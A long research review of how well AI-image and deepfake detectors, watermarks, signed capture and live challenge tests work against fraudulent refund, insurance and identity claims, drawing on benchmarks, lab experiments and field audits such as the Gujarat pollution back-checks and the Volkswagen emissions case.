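Photos often reach a checker after an app has shrunk and recompressed them, or as screenshots. Gushchin and colleagues organised a competition with images from 42 generators to measure the effect of such changes. They gave half of the test images one to five random distortions, including blur, noise, compression and attempts to erase watermarks.

The winning team's AUROC was 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones, which means the chance that its detector rated a random fake as less suspicious than a random genuine image rose from 0.3% to 2.8%. The ninth-placed team scored almost as well on clean images, at 0.995, but only 0.834 on distorted ones, so a buyer who saw only the clean scores could not have known that the winner's detector handled distortion much better.

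The organisers left commercial generators out of the training data they supplied, so that the test would include generators the detectors had not been trained on. But the winning team added images from commercial generators, including GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, to its training data, so its score partly reflects that extra training. Two members of that team later co-wrote *WildAIGC-Bench*, which did not test the winning system.

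Screenshots also pose a problem because they include captions, buttons and other parts of the screen. In Yu and colleagues' set of 126 such fakes, cropping to the picture alone raised the share that visual detectors caught by an average of 5 percentage points. The share caught by one detector, AIDE, rose from 12% to 35%.

### People and general-purpose models as judges

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* found that forensic analysts were still more accurate than even commercial detectors and detectors retrained on its material. The evidence on ordinary people is weaker. In *AI can create fake rental damage*, SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, shows readers three damage photos, two of them fake, and says 40% of people can't tell which is which. If the other 60% picked out the genuine photo, that is well above the 33% expected from guessing.

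Among machines, general-purpose multimodal models did best in Yu and colleagues' test, ahead of models built for forensics. FakeVLM caught more fakes than Gemini, but it also flagged half of the genuine photos as fake, so its d′ is about 0.4, compared with 1.4 for PE-518 and 2.4 for Gemini. Yu and colleagues ran the general-purpose models with reasoning off or set low where possible, so these models might do better with full reasoning.

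Part of the general models' advantage comes from information other than how the picture looks. Cropping helped the visual detectors but lowered the share of fakes the general models caught by an average of 13 percentage points. The share fell by 45 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both the text of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark. Knowledge of events also helped Kimi K3, which correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire in question. Models have no comparable knowledge about a stranger's mug, so these scores probably overstate how well they would judge a photo submitted for a refund.

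### Genuine files that people take for fakes

O'Hanlon reported that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the loss adjuster Woodgate & Clark, warned in September 2026 about genuine claim footage being dismissed as AI-made. Tests of public detectors make the concern plausible.

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, ran 15 authentic photos of the Iran war through five AI image detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Ten of the 75 verdicts were wrong. ScamAI, whose website gives its accuracy as 95.3%, made six of the errors, while Hive and Sightengine made none. But Sightengine caught only five of 15 photos that NewsGuard had used AI to alter heavily. AI or Not caught all 15, but it also flagged 87% of the photos in which AI had only improved the lighting and blurred the background. With 15 photos of each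 kind, the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the tools differ in how much AI editing makes a photo count as fake.

Of the shop's 20,000 claims, 1,000 are false. If the detection and false-alarm rates in Yu and colleagues' study carried over to refund photos, the average visual detector would flag 276 of the false claims and 2,204 honest ones, so 89% of the flagged claims would be honest. Gemini would flag 600 false claims and 298 honest ones, so a third of its flagged claims would be honest.

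In public disputes, people can use a false alarm as evidence. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to counter rumours of his death, users circulated a result from Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues report that a filter or light edit had apparently misled the tool, and that evidence from outside the file, other pictures of the café, confirmed the video. Forensic results can themselves be doubtful. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) discusses an image that purports to be a heatmap analysis of a photo taken in Iran.

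A detector can also be right about a file and still mislead people about the event. An AFP news agency report in Al-Monitor (2026) describes authentic war photos that people had "enhanced" with AI. One example shows a kneeling US pilot with four fingers on each hand and carries a watermark from Google's AI tools. The watermark is good evidence that AI altered the picture, but not that the event it shows never happened.

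### Watermarks and signed capture

That watermark, SynthID, is an invisible pattern that Google's tools add to the images they make. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that it can survive screenshots, resizing and compression, and that fact-checkers at Snopes used it to expose a hoax photo of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital. A missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is real, since a forger can use another company's generator.

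Reading the watermark through a chatbot has been less reliable. The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers from Google's Gemini about the same image, and Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, had the same problem with a video within a single chat. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five images as made or edited with AI, although the politicians who shared them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

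Signed capture takes the opposite approach and marks genuine photos. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and produces the signed provenance records described earlier. It works roughly as follows:

1. The camera or app takes the picture and computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. It writes down statements about the picture, such as the device, the time and whether a camera or an AI generator produced it.
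3. It puts the hash and the statements into a record and signs the record with a private key. The key normally belongs to the device, the app or the company behind it, and not to the photographer. A certificate links the key to its owner.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
5. The checker recomputes the hash, verifies the signature with the matching public key, and looks up whether a trusted authority issued the certificate.

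A valid signature shows that the signed content has not changed since the key's owner signed it. It does not show that the picture is a photograph, because an AI company can validly sign a generated image whose record says it was generated. The checker therefore has to read the record's statements as well, and a stated time is only as reliable as the clock that supplied it. Even a perfect record does not show whether the scene was staged.

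The other gap is that most genuine files have no signature. Many devices do not sign photos, and a screenshot is a new file that lacks the original's record. Suppose 10% of honest customers and no forgers send a photo with a valid camera signature. A signature would then be excellent evidence of an honest claim, but its absence would raise the chance of a false claim only from 5% to about 5.5%. If the shop insisted on signatures, it would turn away 90% of its honest customers.

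*Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (Ibrahim, 2026) argues that AI systems should make important decisions only from authenticated images. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells signed capture and so has an interest in making it compulsory, but concedes that it is no "silver bullet" and will take time to spread. The article cites a survey by the data company Verisk in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents and only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. These figures suggest that insurers have a problem, but they don't measure how much signed capture would reduce it.

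### The case for inspecting the file

The best argument for inspection is that it costs very little and requires nothing more from the customer. The second-placed system in Gushchin and colleagues' competition processes 2.21 images a second on one graphics processor, or about 190,000 a day, and its AUROC on distorted images was also 0.972. Inspection doesn't disadvantage an honest customer who has thrown the mug away, and a dishonest customer can't avoid it by declining to send a video.

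For many past events, the file is all that remains. A checker can't ask for a second photo of an explosion, but can use the file to search for earlier copies. PolitiFact describes a picture that people linked to the 2026 war with Iran. A reverse-image search traced it to a Reuters photo from May 2023. A video of an explosion was from a chemical warehouse in China in 2015. Both were real, so a perfect detector of AI-generated media would not have flagged either. The search worked because it compared the files with dated records that the people sharing them did not control.

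Inspection can also make probing cheaper by showing which claims to probe. Suppose the shop's detector is as good as Gemini was in Yu and colleagues' test, errors are independent, and the earlier figures still apply for the $15 mug and the $5 loss from refusing an honest customer. A flag raises the chance that a claim is false from 5% to 67%, and a clean result lowers it to 2%. Asking for a new photo with a random code is worth about 57 cents for each flagged claim but only 4 cents for each cleared one. If the request costs five cents, the shop should send it only to the roughly 4% of customers whose photos the detector flags.

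## Experiments on challenging live callers and cameras

The pass rates for the shop's random code were invented, but researchers have measured real ones for a related problem, in which a caller uses AI to imitate someone else's face or voice during a live call.

### Why a challenge can expose a live fake

Face-swapping software works on one video frame at a time. It finds the caller's face, locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, generates the victim's face in the same pose, and blends it onto the caller's head. A program that imitates a webcam then feeds the result into the call, which makes this an injection attack. Live voice converters similarly process short stretches of sound.

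Deepfake generators work best on material like what they were trained on, which is mostly frontal faces and ordinary speech. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposes asking a suspicious caller to do something that is easy for a person but very hard for a generator, such as turning around or pressing on their nose. The generator either leaves the action out or makes obvious errors.

A random request, such as asking the caller to turn their head to the left, stops them from playing a recording. But a live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, so the fake face turns left too. Most of these methods therefore still need a person or a detector to look for signs of forgery in the response. The challenge helps if it makes genuine and fake footage easier to tell apart.

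### Visual challenges

In *Gotcha*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) recorded 47 people performing eight challenges: turning their heads, covering part of their faces with a hand, sunglasses or a face mask, pressing on their faces, sticking out their tongues, changing expression, and sitting in front of a flashing light. Three generators (LIA, FSGAN and DeepFaceLab) then put each participant's face on the others, which brought the total to about 56,000 videos, including the originals.

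Forty-three people who had passed a short test on spotting errors rated how fake each video in a sample of 150 looked and whether the person in it had performed the task. Their ratings separated fake from genuine videos with an AUROC of 88.6%, compared with 73.2% for an automated scoring model. The sample left out LIA because it failed most of the challenges outright.

The change in ratings is more informative than these figures, which do not isolate the effect of the challenges. Challenges raised the average "degradation" score of DeepFaceLab's fakes by 25%, but also raised that of genuine videos by 12%. FSGAN's fakes already looked poor without a challenge, and their score rose by only 6%. The challenges therefore helped mainly against DeepFaceLab, the more convincing of the two generators.

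The automated scores varied widely between challenges. Face masks raised the average degradation from 12.7% with no challenge to 30.5%, but sunglasses lowered it slightly, to 11.9%. In some fakes the generator had left out the requested action, so the scoring model rated an ordinary face. A checker therefore also needs to confirm that the caller did what was asked.

### Challenges for voices

Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, include this confirmation in D-CAPTCHA, a system for phone calls. It asks the caller to perform a random task, such as humming a particular tune, and then applies four checks:

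1. **Time.** The response must begin within about one second.
2. **Realism.** A detector looks for signs of synthetic speech.
3. **Task.** A classifier tests whether the caller performed the task.
4. **Identity.** A voice-recognition model compares the response with a sample recorded just before the challenge, so the caller cannot switch the voice converter off for the task.

Twenty volunteers recorded themselves speaking normally and performing nine tasks, and the voice converter StarGANv2-VC produced the fakes. D-CAPTCHA was 91% to 100% accurate, depending on the task. The best detector was 71% accurate on ordinary speech without challenges.

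This experiment compares a combination of three models with a single detector, and it left out the time limit. SpecRNet, the detector that did best on ordinary speech, did worse on all nine tasks. Its AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.538 when callers clapped while talking, while another detector's rose from 0.949 to 0.978 on the same task. So the challenges made the forgery easier for some detectors to detect and harder for others, and much of the system's advantage probably came from checking the task and the identity.

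In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested 20 audio challenges on 100 speakers, using a newer voice converter, FreeVC. Their automated score combines whether the caller performed the task, whether the words are still recognisable, and how natural the speech sounds. Its AUROC was 56% on ordinary speech, which is close to guessing, about 74% on average across all the challenges, and 88.7% on the ten best. The last figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the ten partly by their scores on the same recordings. The most effective challenges were talking over instrumental music (98%), speaking foreign words (97%) and cupping a hand over the mouth (97%).

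They also tested how people and machines could share the decision, on a harder set with equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who see the machine's verdict | 79.4% |
| People, unless the machine is more confident | 84.5% |
| Machine alone | 87.7% |

People who had first answered wrongly switched to the machine's correct verdict 45% of the time, but people who had answered correctly switched to its wrong verdict 30% of the time. The machine alone was the most accurate. Mittal and colleagues still prefer to leave people in control because a wrongly disconnected call, unlike an email in a spam folder, cannot be recovered.

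### Probing without asking the caller to do anything

Some probes change the caller's surroundings instead. Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, briefly display a shape on the caller's screen. A real cornea reflects the shape, and software compares the reflection with the original. This is closer to the questions in interactive proofs, because the checker knows the right answer in advance and doesn't have to decide whether a face looks natural. But the caller's computer also receives the shape, so the method works only while generators fail to reproduce the reflection.

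In tests on Zoom with two users, the genuine reflections matched the shape. Fakes from Avatarify and DeepFaceLive had almost no correlation with it. The tests show that the method can work, but with so few users and no reported error rates, it is unclear how often it would fail.

The user's distance from the screen probably matters a great deal. The users sat about 30 cm away, where Guo and colleagues estimate that the reflection covers roughly 256 pixels, or 16 by 16. By the same formula, the reflection would cover only about 4 by 4 pixels at 60 cm.

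Xie and Luo (2024), in *Shaking the Fake*, use the vibration motor in the caller's phone to detect generated faces. Their system, SFake, switches the motor on and off in a random pattern, which moves the camera by about a thousandth of a millimetre and slightly blurs the picture. The blur on a real face follows this pattern, but the blur on a generated face usually does not, because the generator fails to reproduce such small changes.

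To test SFake, the researchers recorded 15 people on eight phones and made fakes with five generators. SFake's accuracy was between 95.2% and 98.8%, although it had trained on fakes from only one of the five. It beat six other detectors on fakes from four generators and came a close second on the fifth. However, the researchers cut ten four-second clips from each 20-second recording, so the clips must overlap. They chose the training clips at random, so SFake had probably trained on some of the test footage.

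The phones also stood on a holder, 20 cm from the face. When a person held the phone, accuracy fell to 58%. Tracking the outline of the face to correct for hand movement brought it back to 92%.

*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) proposes estimating where the caller is looking and comparing that with what the call is showing on the caller's screen. In conversation, a person's gaze follows what is on the screen in ways that a deepfake may not reproduce. The method needs no special pattern or vibration.

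### Which challenges have aged

The generators in most of these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran a newer test with six people and 108 live sessions. The participants appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion to impersonate someone else in the other 72. The same detector, which had not been trained on either tool, scored every session. The table gives its AUC for each kind of action.

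| Caller's action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combine two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than holding still did. This is the only difference in the table whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and with eight comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. A plausible cause is that FaceFusion ran with a feature that keeps objects in front of the face intact, so a hand no longer disrupts the picture as it did with older tools. In the earlier GOTCHA study, Mittal and colleagues spent about three weeks training an improved version of DeepFaceLab, which then handled several challenges well, especially those that cover the face.

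Head turns still look useful, although the evidence for any single action is weak. Across whole sessions, the AUC was 0.878 for the still segment and 0.988 for the average over all the actions. However, the still segment lasted only two seconds, and each session then had at least five actions. A detector usually does better with more footage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a longer still recording would have produced.

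Fakes also typically took about a second longer to satisfy the system, and response time alone separated fake from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732. Such delays are far too long and variable for distance bounding. They were most informative when callers covered their faces, which partly makes up for the weaker visual evidence. Firc and colleagues warn that an attacker with a faster computer could shorten the delay.

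Audio challenges have also become less effective. In the PITCH study, Mittal and colleagues found that six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks were ineffective against FreeVC. Their scores included 51% for clapping, 54% for coughing or whistling and 57% for imitating an accent. Some of the decline may come from a difference in scoring, since D-CAPTCHA compares the caller's voice before and during the task and PITCH does not.

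Attackers can also target the models that judge the response. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt D-CAPTCHA and attacked it with fake audio, altered in ways that listeners are not meant to notice. These attacks succeeded about 32% of the time against the realism detector and 31% against the task classifier. Retraining the models on manipulated audio cut the rates to 2.3% and 0.6%. An attacker who adapts to the retrained models might do better.

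Defenders can respond with several different challenges, which strain different parts of a generator. Repeating one challenge adds little. When Mittal and colleagues gave their improved DeepFaceLab four challenges in a row, the degradation scores from both people and the automated model rose to nearly 90%. They report these scores only for the fakes, and challenges also make genuine videos look worse, so it is unknown how many honest callers would fail the sequence.

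Chen and Xu (2026), in *RoboFake*, consider a more distant threat, in which an attacker could place a robot with a lifelike face in front of a genuine camera instead of using generated video. Vibration would blur the robot's face like any other object, and a hand would cover it normally. Current face robots do not look human enough for a realistic test, and the study did not try any challenges on them.

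### How laboratories certify liveness tests

A company that sells a liveness test can have a laboratory evaluate it under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing and reporting how well a system detects presentation attacks. The laboratory presents false objects, such as printed photos, screens and masks, to the system's camera. It also tests genuine users. It then reports two error rates:

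- **APCER** (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
- **BPCER** (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine presentations that the system rejects as attacks.

A buyer needs to know both rates and which attacks the laboratory used, because a system that detects every printed photo may still accept a good mask.

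Firc and colleagues report an APCER of 2.8% (two of 72 attacks accepted) and a BPCER of 11.1% (four of 36 genuine sessions rejected) for their complete system. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.1. But the samples are so small that, even if the sessions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the BPCER would run from about 3% to 26%.

Error rates can also change when video is processed differently. Chen and Xu set a small mobile model's threshold so that it rejected 5% of the genuine frames in a standard collection. After they cropped, resized and recompressed the same videos, the model rejected 14%. A certified BPCER may therefore understate how often a service rejects genuine video if the service processes video differently from the laboratory.

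A good score on presentation attacks is weak evidence that a system resists injection attacks, which bypass the camera. Firc and colleagues use the error rates from ISO/IEC 30107-3 but note that their own attacks, which used a virtual camera, fall outside the standard's scope.

According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), the European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 defines methods of injection attack and a framework for evaluating defences, including tests with genuine users. Another European specification, ETSI TS 119 461, covers identity checks for trust services such as those that issue electronic signatures. Its updated version requires independent testing of injection detection under CEN/TS 18099.

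These tests examine defences that check the source of the video as well as the face in it. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a model that recognises virtual-camera software with high accuracy. The model does not cover attacks that bypass this software, such as by overwriting the video feed, and is meant to work alongside a liveness test. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* uses the phone's motion sensors instead. A hand-held phone moves slightly during a selfie, whereas an emulated phone on a desktop computer may report no movement or movement that looks wrong.

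### The burden on honest users

A BPCER of 11.1% would be a serious problem for a large service. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 new customers and 1% of them are impostors. With the error rates from Firc and colleagues' small study, the bank would stop 97 of the 100 impostors but also reject about 1,100 honest customers. Roughly 92% of the people it rejected would be honest. The bank would need to give them another way to prove who they are, such as visiting a branch.

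Honest people also sometimes fail to do what a challenge asks. In the PITCH study, evaluators judged that genuine speakers had performed the requested task in 86% of the recordings they checked. The figure was 43% for speaking while holding the nose, which was one reason Mittal and colleagues dropped that challenge.

People seem willing to perform the challenges. The 100 PITCH participants gave each of the ten best challenges a median rating of "willing" or "very willing", and a typical challenge took about six seconds. In the GOTCHA study, 25 people rated how willing they would be to perform various tasks to verify themselves in an online meeting. They were more willing to remove their glasses than to poke their cheeks, and the tasks with middling ratings were the most effective against fakes. Both groups had volunteered for research on the subject, so a bank's customers might be less patient.

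Evidence on poor connections is limited. SFake's accuracy dropped sharply when Xie and Luo reduced the video resolution below 1920 by 1080 pixels. They point out that the main video-call services support that resolution, but a caller with a slow connection may not get it. Mittal and colleagues note that the GOTCHA study did not test poor connections.

There is even less evidence on disability and skin tone. None of these studies reports how often people with disabilities fail, although some tasks would clearly exclude some of them, such as spoken instructions for deaf callers or hand gestures for people who cannot raise an arm. In the PITCH study, Mittal and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds for people with known speech impediments but do not test this. The six people in Firc and colleagues' study came from one broad ethnic group. The 47 in the GOTCHA study were more diverse, but the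 study gives no error rates by skin tone.

### What these experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, the impostor had no chance to improvise. For GOTCHA, D-CAPTCHA, PITCH and SFake, researchers recorded people following instructions and ran the generators on the recordings afterwards. A real impostor could claim that the camera is broken, blame the connection, or hang up and try again with a more trusting employee. Firc and colleagues ran their attacks live, but they excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were. The excluded sessions may include both failed attacks and honest users who struggled.

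The judges also knew that fakes were likely. Yasur and colleagues asked 41 volunteers to rate voice clips, two-thirds of which were fake, and estimate that the best converter fooled them 46% of the time. They expect a real victim, who isn't listening for errors and may be under pressure, to miss more fakes. But a system that issues challenges automatically does not depend on the victim becoming suspicious.

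The studies also concern faces and voices, so their error rates do not apply to the cracked mug. A generator that cannot keep a face intact behind a moving hand may be able to add a code to a still photo easily, particularly if the customer has several minutes to reply.

A caller who uses no generator will pass most of these tests. GOTCHA and PITCH are easy to introduce because they need no earlier recording of the person the caller claims to be, but this also means they check only for signs of synthesis. An impostor who phones a company that has never heard the real customer's voice can speak normally.

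## Field evidence from audits, fraud and an AI shopkeeper

Field researchers don't know in advance which submissions are fake, unlike laboratory researchers, who make the fakes themselves. They can find out by sending a second, independent checker to a random sample of cases, including cases where nothing looks wrong. Economists did this with pollution audits in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

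Factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and files a report with the regulator. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a more lenient one next time. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

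Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a treatment group, for which they changed four things:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Pay.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
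- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- **Bonus.** In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

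Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of control plants, whose auditors had not been warned of the possibility. The table compares the two sets of readings across all pollutants, using approximate shares calculated from the study's regression results.

| Plants | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Back-check readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
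| Treatment | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The treatment therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. False reports were especially common for some pollutants. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Even if the auditors were right about every plant that did comply, more than half of their reports of compliance were false.

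At control plants, 73% of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. A regulator could have recognized this cluster as a warning sign from the reports alone, but it had possible innocent explanations. Plants might have spent just enough on equipment to pass, or the regulator might have set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. Only 19% of the independent back-check readings were in that range, which was evidence against both explanations. The back-checks also let the researchers distinguish a true reading just under the limit from an invented one, which no analysis of the reports could do.

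Some of the gap may come from plants preparing for visits rather than from dishonest auditors. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters for the day, whereas the back-checkers arrived without warning. Pollution also varies from day to day, but random variation would make the auditors' readings too high about as often as too low.

The treatment also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at treatment plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

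Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. A few very dirty control plants also affect the estimated average reduction. It drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings are genuine.

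### How much of the effect came from the back-checks

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the back-checks because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, but some explanations fit the data better than others.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for plants in both groups. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant. So the result does not depend on more honest firms joining the treatment. Extra income alone cannot explain it either, because a firm also had that income when it visited its control plants.

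The bonus probably mattered. When it began, reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump. Any effect of the bonus is also partly an effect of checking, because nobody can pay for accuracy without an independent reading to compare with.

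The evidence for a separate effect of back-checks is the most tentative. During the survey of control plants, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at other control plants. At treatment plants, where auditors had expected back-checks for nearly two years, a recent back-check made no difference. We would expect this if the surprise visits taught auditors that somebody might check their control plants too.

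Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. With random assignment alone, auditors could still have saved money by inventing readings. The 80% reduction is therefore the combined effect of an independent check and auditors having reasons to care about its result.

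In another experiment, the same economists doubled the inspection rate for some plants and chose the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The economists suspect that the random visits were poorly targeted. Random checks are a good way to measure how common violations are, but a regulator who wants to catch the worst polluters may have more success by choosing which plants to inspect.

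### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

The American test for diesel emissions was already a physical check, in which a laboratory ran the car on rollers and measured its exhaust. The test was weak because the manufacturer knew in advance the standard cycle of speeds the car would follow.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports exhaust measurements taken on ordinary roads instead. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the work after reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in use. The team at West Virginia University fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington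 State. The table shows their results for nitrogen oxides. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

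The laboratory belonged to California's air regulator, so the low readings did not come from the manufacturer. A fault in the cars is an unlikely explanation, because the team had checked all three for fault codes. The engines were also warm during the road tests, which normally lowers emissions, whereas the laboratory cycle includes a cold start.

Driving conditions explain some of the variation. Car B met the limit at a steady speed on flat stretches of highway but averaged six times the limit over the long trip. Thompson and colleagues did not name the three cars and limited their conclusions to them. The measurements could not show why the results differed so much from the laboratory's. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies cars A and B as Volkswagens.

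EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, an account by the US environmental regulator, describes software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with this software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

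The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and its routine checks had not revealed the problem. Testing more cars the same way would not have helped much, because the software was designed to recognise the test. A shop that asks every customer for the same pose and code has the same weakness. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software.

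### Refund claims

Fraud with generated media is measured much less well than either of these cases. Most of the evidence comes from individual incidents, and accounts of them often omit whether anyone tried an independent check.

肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, reports in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily* that a court in Hunan province convicted a man of refund fraud. He sent sellers AI-generated pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, got refunds without returning anything, and resold the fruit, which was fine. He did this with more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan in total. One platform worker in Zhang and colleagues' study said claims under 20 yuan are basically approved outright, but his orders averaged roughly 160 yuan. A courier could have collected some of the fruit, and the platforms' own records could have shown an unusual number of refunds. The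 report does not explain what exposed him.

A clothing seller in the same report tried something close to a challenge. A customer said a garment did not fit and asked for a refund without returning it. The seller agreed on condition that the customer cut it up first. The customer sent a photo that showed neat, saw-toothed cuts, but the garment's bow and pattern were missing. An AI tool also flagged the picture as possibly synthetic. When the seller listed the problems, the customer withdrew the request, but applied again the next day and asked the platform to step in. The seller refused the claim, but the platform paid it.

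The request to cut up the garment was a good idea because it required a change in the real world, but accepting a photo as proof made the check weak. Requiring the garment's return would have been a stronger check, since the complaint was only about its size. 肖 does not report that the platform asked for this, and the story comes only from the seller.

A porcelain seller also recognised a fake damage photo. To deal with the claim, the seller had to arrange a packing video with the courier, consult the police and contact the platform repeatedly, and the shop listed no new products for several days. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted in the report, proposes that software handle small, ordinary claims and that people review claims involving large orders, new accounts or customers who often ask for refunds, comparing them with shipping videos and delivery records. This follows the earlier rule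 of trying easy checks first, except that the choice of who gets the harder check depends on the customer's history as well as the look of the photo.

Fraudsters also fake the paperwork that is meant to confirm a claim. Digiday quotes the head of a returns company as saying that customers use AI to make receipts showing that they dropped off a return with UPS or the US Postal Service. Another vendor describes fake police reports for parcels supposedly lost in transit. A shop can check the receipt against the carrier's own record of parcels it accepted, and can check the police report by calling the station on a number the shop finds itself. The article does not establish how often retailers do either. A shop that refunds a customer when it sees a drop-off receipt is relying on another image instead of its strongest probe, which is waiting for the goods to come back.

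None of these reports shows how common the fraud is. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) classifies the practice as an "incident" rather than a possible future "hazard" because sellers have already lost money, but one real case is enough for that classification.

### Insurance claims

Insurers have the same problem with larger sums. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that Australian insurers think their defences have not kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork. This is the industry's opinion of its own readiness, not a count of fraudulent claims.

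Most of the figures come from companies that sell detection. *A new fraud threat for insurers* (Davison, 2026) presents material from SAS, including its survey with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Only 7% of anti-fraud professionals thought their organisation was more than moderately prepared for fraud that uses AI, and none of those in insurance did. The article also puts the cost of insurance fraud to US consumers at $308.6 billion a year. That figure covers all kinds of fraud, so it doesn't show how much involves generated images.

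In one case, a large short-term rental platform found that a host had used digitally manipulated photos to accuse a guest of causing thousands of dollars' worth of damage. The photos were the submitted evidence, and an inspector could have checked them independently by going to the property to look at the furniture. Davison does not say whether anyone did, or how the platform discovered the manipulation.

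SAS's own product is an example of how the industry tends to respond. When an insurer asked for help with a surge of fraudulent receipts, SAS built a system that reads the text of each document, looks for signs of manipulation and calculates a risk score. The insurer can use the score to approve a claim, reject it or send it to a person. All of the automated steps described examine the submitted file. Asking the shop that supposedly issued the receipt would test whether the sale took place, but it would require the shop's cooperation and a way to protect customers' privacy.

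### Identity checks and video calls

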